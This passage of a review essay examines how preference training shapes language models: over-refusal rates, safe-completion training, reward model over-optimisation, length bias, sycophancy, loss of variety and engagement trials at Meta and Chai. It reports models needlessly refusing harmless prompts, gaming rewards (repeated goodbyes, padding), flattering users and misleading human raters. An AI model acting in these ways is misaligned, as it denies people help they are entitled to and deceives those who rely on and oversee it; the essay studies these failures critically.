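Human ratings clearly taught the model to refuse. They almost eliminated disallowed content on WildChat, but the model also refused about 15% of harmless prompts. The written rules were slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals, and they needed only 518 responses labelled by people. Because the rules are not human preferences, their success is evidence for precise instructions and a good automatic grader rather than for RLHF. The grader had to be large, since the largest judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

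The paper's main measure, an F1 score that combines the first two columns, is 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for the human ratings and 95.8 for no safety training. A model that often helps with harmful requests still scores well on the first column, because that column covers responses to all the prompts and about four fifths of those were harmless. The F1 scores therefore don't show that a model is better off without human safety data. On WildChat, the model with no safety training produced disallowed content almost a third of the time. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, gave a figure of about 14% but ranked the three models in the same order.

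The 84.7% in the row for human ratings means that the model refused about 43 of the 283 prompts that the human judges considered harmless. At most 198 of these prompts came from XSTest. At the 4.5% refusal rate implied by its XSTest score of 95.5%, the model would have refused only about nine of them, which leaves roughly 34 refusals among the 85 or so real requests, or 40%. This estimate is rough because the two columns come from different judges. But it suggests that questions about killing a Python process are much easier than the borderline requests people really send, and that a good XSTest score is weak evidence that a model rarely over-refuses.

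Training a medium-sized model only on helpfulness did not make it less safe. The share of responses without disallowed content rose from about 71% after supervised fine-tuning to about 85% after reinforcement learning, perhaps because the helpfulness data rewarded politeness. This differs from the results for Sparrow and the Anthropic models, so the side effects of helpfulness training probably depend on which requests the data contain.

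### What counts as a refusal

Over-refusal remains a problem in 2026, including for the Apertus models. Measuring it requires a definition of refusal, and researchers don't all use the same one.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) defines a refusal as any response that withholds the requested information, even without an explicit no. This includes replies that dwell on risks or offer only surface-level advice. An answer that works through a hypothetical or mistaken request counts as compliance. The study reports how often models comply with two sets of harmful prompts, where the rate should be low, and with harmless prompts from XSTest and a similar test called OKTest, where it should be high. It also compares training examples that only state the refusal, only give the reason, or do both.

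*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses on a scale of severity. Level 1 is a direct answer, level 3 is a plain refusal with little explanation, and level 5 is a response that lectures the user, ends the conversation or also refuses safe related requests. For training on harmless prompts, the study averages a helpfulness reward from a general reward model with a reward from a language model that checks for refusals. Because this check looks for explicit refusals, on its own it could reward a model for replacing "I can't help with that" with a vague answer. The helpfulness reward has to prevent this.

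If someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, a model might explain which ones to keep apart and what to do after breathing fumes, but leave out the quantities. *Refuse without Refusal* would count this as a refusal if the quantities were the point of the question. The same answer would score 2 on the five-level scale, as a partial refusal with a useful alternative. The two studies' over-refusal rates are therefore not comparable, even on the same prompts.

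### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI now aims for partial answers like this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes its move from refusal training to safe-completion training. Refusal training teaches the model to decide whether a request is acceptable, then comply or decline. This works badly when the same words could come from a worried parent or a poisoner, because the model can't tell which it is dealing with. Safe-completion training instead scores the output, penalising unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewarding the model for helping directly or indirectly, such as by suggesting a safe alternative.

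The model first learns through supervised fine-tuning to reason about written safety policies. It then learns through reinforcement learning to give as much help as the policies allow. In the cleaning example, a model trained this way does not need to guess the person's intention, because the warning is useful to the parent and of little use to the poisoner.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which was trained this way, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse harmful requests. The safe-completion models were safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, their remaining failures were less severe, and they were substantially more helpful. They did better in both human and automatic evaluations. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the training caused the improvement.

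The approach also avoids a problem that Bai and colleagues had with the reply "I can't answer that". If a bare refusal and a safe, informative reply get the same harmlessness score, training doesn't favour the informative one, which is harder to learn. Giving credit for indirect help raises the informative reply's score above that of the refusal.

### False premises and questions without answers

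When a question has a false premise or the model doesn't know the answer, the best response is to say so. One person asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. Their instructions for the final evaluation did tell labellers that a good answer should correct such a premise, but a reward model can't learn much about a type of question that is rare in its training data.

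OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement illustrates the model's improvement over InstructGPT with a question about Columbus arriving in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT's answer stated that he had died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him. OpenAI selected this single example, and it doesn't show how often ChatGPT corrected false premises or which part of its training was responsible.

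Teaching a model to answer "I don't know" when it hasn't learned a fact is harder. According to the announcement, the ideal answer in supervised fine-tuning depends on what the model has learned, but the example reflects what the labeller knows. If a labeller writes that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, a model that has already learned this fact is trained to state it, while a model that hasn't is trained to guess confidently. If the labeller writes "I don't know" instead, a model that has learned the fact is trained to answer as if it hadn't.

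Reinforcement learning could in principle fix this, because it scores the model's own answers. But it works only if the labellers can recognise mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an answer that the labeller recognises as wrong earns −1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right and labellers catch every mistake, the average reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

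The model should therefore answer only when p is above one half. If labellers catch only half of the mistakes and reward the rest as correct, a wrong answer earns 0 on average, so the average reward for answering is p. Guessing then earns more on average than admitting ignorance, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

Bai and colleagues tested Anthropic's reward models on pairs of responses written to contrast good and bad behaviour, and found three cases in which the largest model was confidently wrong. In all three, it preferred a polished but misleading response to one that admitted ignorance. When the question was about how American presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors to an apology and a suggestion to search for the answer. This evidence is limited because there were only three cases and people had written the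 responses, whereas the reward model had learned from text written by language models. The apology was also not very helpful, so the example shows that honesty and helpfulness can conflict, as well as that a reward model can miss a factual error.

Glaese and colleagues measured the same tendency in Sparrow. They used questions about short descriptions of people, some of which leave out the information needed to answer. A question might ask which of two people was bad with computers when the description gives no indication, so the right answer is "I don't know". Before reinforcement learning, the model got 87% of these unanswerable questions right with five examples in its prompt. Afterwards it got 65%, because it gave that answer much less often. Its wrong answers also tended to follow stereotypes.

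Preference training doesn't always have this effect, since OLMo 3 Instruct declined more factual questions after DPO. InstructGPT also became better at abstaining when asked to. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. InstructGPT tended to give that reply where GPT-3 more often stated something false. Like the test with toxic text, this shows a model following its instructions, but an ordinary user asking about Burkina Faso is unlikely to tell the model what to do when unsure.

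## Experiments on whether preferred text is better text

A win rate is how often judges chose a model's text, so it measures quality only if judges choose the better text. Training on their choices improves quality only if the reward model's scores keep matching those choices as the policy changes. Experiments have found that both conditions can fail, though some of the failures are smaller than early reports suggested.

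### Training too hard against a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the SFT model and others moved far from it. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually people were less likely to choose the summaries that the reward model scored higher. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model. For a 48-token summary, that means the policy made each token about 180 times as probable, on average, as the SFT model would.

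Every point on such a curve needs new human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 comparisons, and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They could then optimise against a small reward model and check the results against the gold one.

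They used PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gold score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β means that over-optimisation starts sooner. For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the gold score is 1. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at about 150 answers per prompt. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, a quarter of the gain is lost, although the small reward model's score is still rising. With PPO, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

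Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

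Random error explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the small reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better by the gold score, because noise accounts for half of its lead. Noise like this would only slow the improvement, so a fall in the gold score must have another cause, such as a kind of text that the small model consistently overrates.

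Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth training with a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this closely. Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M, since a larger allowance risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

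Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score.

All of these experiments except the 2020 curve use a model as the final judge, so they can show how training drifts from the source of the labels but not whether the labels were right.

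### How much of the reward is length?

Length is the best-studied feature that a reward model can overrate. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgements collected for WebGPT, votes on answers at the technical forum Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of conversations in which a model had written deliberately better and worse replies.

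To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also ran PPO without any reward model. The reward in that experiment was

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 117 tokens scores 0.75 whatever it contains. Twelve simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the SFT model's answers.

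| Measure | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Win rate of PPO with the reward model (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate of PPO with the length reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Win rate of the longest of eight SFT answers (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |

A reward based only on length worked about as well as one learned from comparisons. The bottom row of the table is evidence that the judges did not simply like long answers. On the WebGPT questions, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and did not beat the ordinary SFT answers, while the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Without the KL penalty, that policy wrote longer answers and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive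 to reach the target length. If they are right, the answers did improve, but the improvement did not come from human preferences.

These reward models were also weak. The WebGPT one correctly predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices, so it may have learned little apart from length. The original WebGPT system used much larger models, and its reward model improved answers in human comparisons. The experiment therefore shows what can happen with a poor reward model, and is weaker evidence about good ones.

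The researchers tried several ways to reduce the bias towards longer answers. On the WebGPT questions, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the shorter answers about as much as the long ones. On RLCD, the same change produced answers that won only 41% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. Penalising length directly often made training fail. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Another change to the reward model's training reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, so some of the bias is avoidable.

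Correcting for length in the evaluation usually shrinks a gain without removing it, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries and Huang and colleagues' adaptive reward model. Such corrections can remove too much of the gain, since extra length is sometimes useful. Adding a length correction to the training objective of direct methods like DPO did not prevent over-optimisation. Win rates still eventually fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse.

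### Confident answers and careless ratings

Labellers can make mistakes that a reward model then reproduces. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Another group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it was factually wrong, strayed off topic or needlessly refused the request.

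The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Needless refusals had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source had a much smaller effect, so a text could contain either and still get a good rating. Harmful content and bad grammar had no measurable effect, but both were too rare in these texts for this result to mean much.

Next, they instructed models to write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, and compared the crowd workers' judgements with their own careful checks. The crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without tone instructions, but the cautious texts actually contained fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

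Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that raters reward confidence, because better answers may also be more confident. The undetected errors are stronger evidence, although the researchers themselves served as the experts. The researchers also found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary, and Llama 2 differs from the other models in many ways besides RLHF.

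Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that, on a reading comprehension test, RLHF raised the share of answers people approved but barely raised the share that were correct.

Choosing only comparisons on which labellers agree might seem an obvious remedy. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on the Reddit comparisons from 2020, some of which several people had labelled. In one pair, all 22 votes went to the same summary. In another, where both summaries asked whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, the vote was 11 to 11. The researchers fitted four reward models, each to 2,000 comparisons with a different pattern of agreement. They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's tau:

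| Comparisons used for training | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| A range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on a range of agreement best predicted people's choices on new Reddit pairs. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that reward models need hard comparisons as well as easy ones, which seems right for coherence and relevance. But this model was much worse at tracking factual consistency than the model trained on the random selection, so predicting preferences well evidently didn't ensure detecting errors well. The researchers trained only one model for each pattern and scored the summaries from the final stage of RLHF only with ROUGE, so it is unclear which training data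 would give readers the best summaries.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because of it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

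To find out whether human preferences were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and used GPT-4 to label how the two responses in each differed on 23 features. A statistical model that predicted the human choice from these labels was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

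Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model used in training Claude 2. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the persuasive response, because the correction gave no explanation and the researchers had picked the persuasive response from 4,096 attempts with the help of another reward model. The model usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive response higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

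Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes, but best-of-n sampling from an earlier model produced fewer responses that repeated users' mistakes. The reward model selected less sycophantic responses when each conversation it scored began with a request for truthful answers.

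Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In three sets of human comparisons, they graded how far each response agreed with the user and also judged whether the user's claim was sound. The last column of the table covers claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged invalid. It gives the probability that the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus the probability that it agreed less.

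| Comparisons | Preferred response more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Gap on invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (crowd workers) | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (five countries) | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | −2.3 |

People do not favour flattery in every setting. In the Anthropic comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, raters mostly rewarded agreement where it was deserved. Chatbot Arena voters, who asked their own questions, were far more likely to reward undeserved agreement.

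In the Anthropic comparisons where the two responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Even a slight preference like this can matter, because in theory training can turn a 60–40 split among labellers into a model that almost always chooses the majority's option.

Real training has not produced anything so extreme. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on every published stage of three open models. The tests measured whether a model gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or flattered people who asked for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after the preference stage. That stage raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later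 increase came in a separate stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's rate of echoing opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

This is good evidence that human preferences aren't the main cause, at least in these models. But their preference stages used DPO or a related method, so the results don't show what PPO does with a reward model fitted to human choices.

### Less variety, better generalisation

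Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF handled inputs unlike those in training better than supervised fine-tuning did, but produced less varied outputs. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), also describes strong generalisation to new prompts and a narrow range of outputs. Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summariser showed this kind of generalisation when it did well on news articles without further training.

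Raters' tastes may cause some of the loss. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to choose text that the pretrained model considers more probable, even between responses that are equally correct. The earlier formula for the best policy shows what follows. Suppose the reward includes a term α log π_SFT(y|x), so that a typical text scores a little higher than an unusual one of the same quality. For texts that are otherwise equally good, the best policy is then

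π\*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 3. If the SFT model opens a story one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, the more common opening then rises to 77%, although nobody thinks it is better. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the raters' taste more precisely.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that traced the loss of variety to the preference stage. After that training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions. Users may want that consistency for factual questions. The paper also describes another cause of sameness in fiction. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's repeated use of lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

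The loss of variety is partly reversible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently make outputs more alike. Some models began with outputs more varied than the target texts and others with outputs less varied, and further fine-tuning moved both closer to the targets' level of variety.

### Factual summaries that judges like less

If overall preferences give too little weight to facts, developers can build comparisons based only on factual consistency. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) built such comparisons without human labels in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*.

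In their method, a model writes two summaries of the same document. Both are found by searching for highly probable text, for example as the top two results of a beam search, so they often differ by only a few words. The model can't learn much about style from a pair that differs in one fact and little else. Two automatic metrics then score each summary. One measures how similar its sentences are to the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies them. Neither is reliable alone, so the researchers keep a pair only if both metrics give the same summary the higher score, which discards 27% to 37% of pairs. They then train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

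They measured the results with AlignScore, a separate automatic test of whether a summary is consistent with its source. They also had GPT-4o mini choose between summaries based on overall quality, including how accurate, informative and readable they were. The table shows the results for Reddit posts.

| Model | AlignScore: start | AlignScore: RLHF | AlignScore: metric pairs | Win rate of metric pairs against start (%) | Win rate of metric pairs against RLHF (%) |
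|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 47.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 46.8 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 43.4 | 39.2 |

RLHF on ordinary human comparisons made all three models less consistent with the source, while training on the metric pairs made them more consistent. Yet the judge chose the RLHF summaries over those from the metric-trained models about 60% of the time. It also preferred the starting models (labelled SFT in the paper) in seven of eight cases, including tests on news articles. When the researchers asked for reasons, the winning summaries turned out to contain more detail, some of it excessive. The metric-trained models had learned to leave out details that might be wrong.

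Whether that is an improvement depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to open a post may like the extra detail, while a lawyer would rather have a shorter summary with nothing made up. One weakness of the result is that AlignScore is an imperfect metric and may miss the same errors as the metrics that supplied the training labels. Another is that the judge was a model, so we don't know whether people would have made the same choices.

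Agreement between the metrics seems to have been important. Training with only one of them sometimes made Llama and a DeepSeek model less consistent, but every model improved when training used both metrics and the filter.

### Scoring qualities separately

Ye and colleagues replaced the overall judgement with a judgement of one quality. A more general fix is to score several qualities and combine the scores by a stated rule. People can supply the scores, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did for coverage, accuracy and coherence. In a rubric or checklist reward, a language model answers specific questions about the text, and the weighted answers become the reward. OpenAI's written safety rules worked this way.

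Suppose someone writes a post explaining that their landlord has kept a £600 deposit, that they have photographs of the clean flat, and that they are wondering whether to go to court. Two summaries compete:

- Summary A: "My landlord kept my £600 deposit even though he admits the flat was spotless and I have photos. Should I take him to court?"
- Summary B: "My landlord kept my deposit. Should I take him to court?"

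Summary A is fuller and more vivid, and a hurried labeller might well choose it. But the post never mentions that the landlord admitted anything. A rubric could score the two like this, with the grader giving the probability that each statement is true:

| Statement about the summary | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It states that the landlord kept the deposit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It includes the writer's question | 2 | 1 | 1 |
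| It mentions the photographs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It has no more than 40 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It makes a claim that is not in the post | −4 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Total reward | | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Summary B wins because the rubric penalises invented claims heavily. Labellers giving an overall preference don't state how much weight they put on such claims, but a rubric requires the developers to choose that weight, so anyone who disagrees can see what to change.

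The result still depends on the grader. If it treated Summary A's confident tone as a sign of accuracy and estimated the probability of an invented claim at 0.2, that summary would score 5.2 and win. Hosking and colleagues found that people make this mistake even when asked specifically about factual errors. When shown a text written for a different request, raters rightly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, although its truth didn't depend on the request. Their poor overall impression had evidently affected their answers to the separate questions.

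A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, for 20 that were likely to make an automatic judge favour sycophantic answers. They then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the risk depends on which criteria a rubric includes. A developer who rewards "supportiveness" should check which answers the grader scores highly for it.

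Separate scores beat a single preference score on some measures but not others. OpenAI's rules avoided most of the needless refusals that human ratings had caused, but slightly reduced safety. Ye and colleagues' factual comparisons gave more consistent summaries than RLHF, but those summaries were less preferred overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared rubrics only with other rubrics. These results support scoring a quality separately when it matters more than general appeal, but they don't establish that rubrics produce better text overall. Another win rate could not settle that by itself, because an overall judgement may underweight the errors that the rubric was written to catch.

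## Evidence from systems in use

A company that runs a chatbot can measure how its users behave, which it can't learn from a panel of judges. The best evidence of this kind comes from randomised trials, usually called A/B tests, in which the company assigns users at random to different models. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a trial covers only the outcomes the company chose to measure, and most companies measure engagement, meaning how much people use the product.

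### Advertisements trained on clicks

One of the cleanest trials tested a model that rewrites advertisements on Facebook. An advertiser enters a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which of them to run, if any. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a reward based on past clicks. Many advertisers had already run several texts with the same image and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and treated the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks as a share of views) as the preferred one. They fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, then trained the language model using PPO with a KL penalty. They also penalised length, because the model otherwise tended to write texts that were too long.

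A ten-week trial in early 2024 randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama, a model trained with reinforcement learning, or the supervised model it had started from. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, but no more advertisements.

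The control was the model from which AdLlama was trained, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training better than most studies of deployed systems do. But Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, and AdLlama's users gave it more variations to choose from. Some of the extra clicks may therefore come from the number of texts rather than their quality. The control model also never learned from the click data. Comparing AdLlama with a third model, trained to imitate only the most-clicked texts, would have shown how much of the gain depended on reinforcement learning.

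Clicks are close to what an advertiser wants, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. The trial did not cover creativity, whether the model followed an advertiser's instructions about tone, or whether advertisements across Facebook became more alike.

### Heart reactions in a chatbot

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who already like a chatbot both give hearts and come back.

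The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward fitted to annotators' comparisons and a separate safety reward. They differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
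| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness reward score, compared with weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The evidence for the smaller increase is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. The larger increase is too big for this to matter much.

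The increase in "bye" is a case of over-optimisation. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. Average length hardly changed, so the usual precaution of controlling for length would not have revealed the problem.

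The heart reward also sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell in both versions trained with the heart reward.

The losses in helpfulness and safety were measured by reward models in offline tests, so the trial doesn't establish that users got worse help. It does show that annotators' preferences and users' reactions can reward different behaviour in a model. Heart reactions seem to have measured warmth more than usefulness, since the replies became more cheerful and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

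### Longer conversations and returning users

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports similar trials on Chai, an app for talking to fictional characters. At each turn, a 6-billion-parameter chatbot wrote four replies, and the app sent the user the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers did not train the chatbot on the reward, so the trials tested the reward signal without reinforcement learning.

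A 30-day trial with new users compared three reward models with no reward model. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length (%) | Change in users still active on day 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
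| User continues | +23.6 | +12.1 |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6 | +24.7 |
| Both | +16.8 | +30.3 |

The signal that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. Users who ask for another reply are complaining directly about the current one, so these requests may be a better guide to what users dislike than the moment they stop typing. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the bottom two rows are not clearly different.

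With more training data and different settings, reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The paper appears unfinished, as a few results are still marked "X", so its exact figures should be treated with some caution. Engagement also depends on more than the text, since adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%. The trials did not measure whether the replies were good, and users may return every day because they enjoy the app or because they find it hard to stop.

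### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta used annotators' comparisons as the main reward for another set of chatbots, the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. In seven-day randomised trials, Meta tested each of the eight against the model then in use. Seven of the eight increased both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all). The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

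These trials show that the updates as a whole increased use, but each update could combine new data, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning and new features. Adding image generation to one version raised breadth by 1.7% on its own. The depth measure is also unreliable if a new model attracts people who would otherwise not have chatted, because the active users in the two groups are then no longer comparable, even though Meta assigned everyone at random.

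Two narrower trials compared training choices. In the first, both models were trained from the same starting model, and reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from older versions. This result, from live users and a different kind of training data, supports Anthropic's earlier finding that comparisons of recent replies are more useful. In the second trial, GRPO gave 1.5% more breadth than online DPO.

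In version 12, the failed release, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed, even though a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's replies above the old one's 70.7% of the time. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65% in successful releases. On internal test conversations, the new version's win rate was only 43.7%. The team concluded that it had over-optimised the model for one kind of conversation, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. That threshold is based on a handful of releases, so other systems may need a different one.

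The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in October's. When annotators chatted with the characters instead of judging recorded conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Training on newer comparisons restored much of the accuracy, so a production system needs a steady supply of human judgements.

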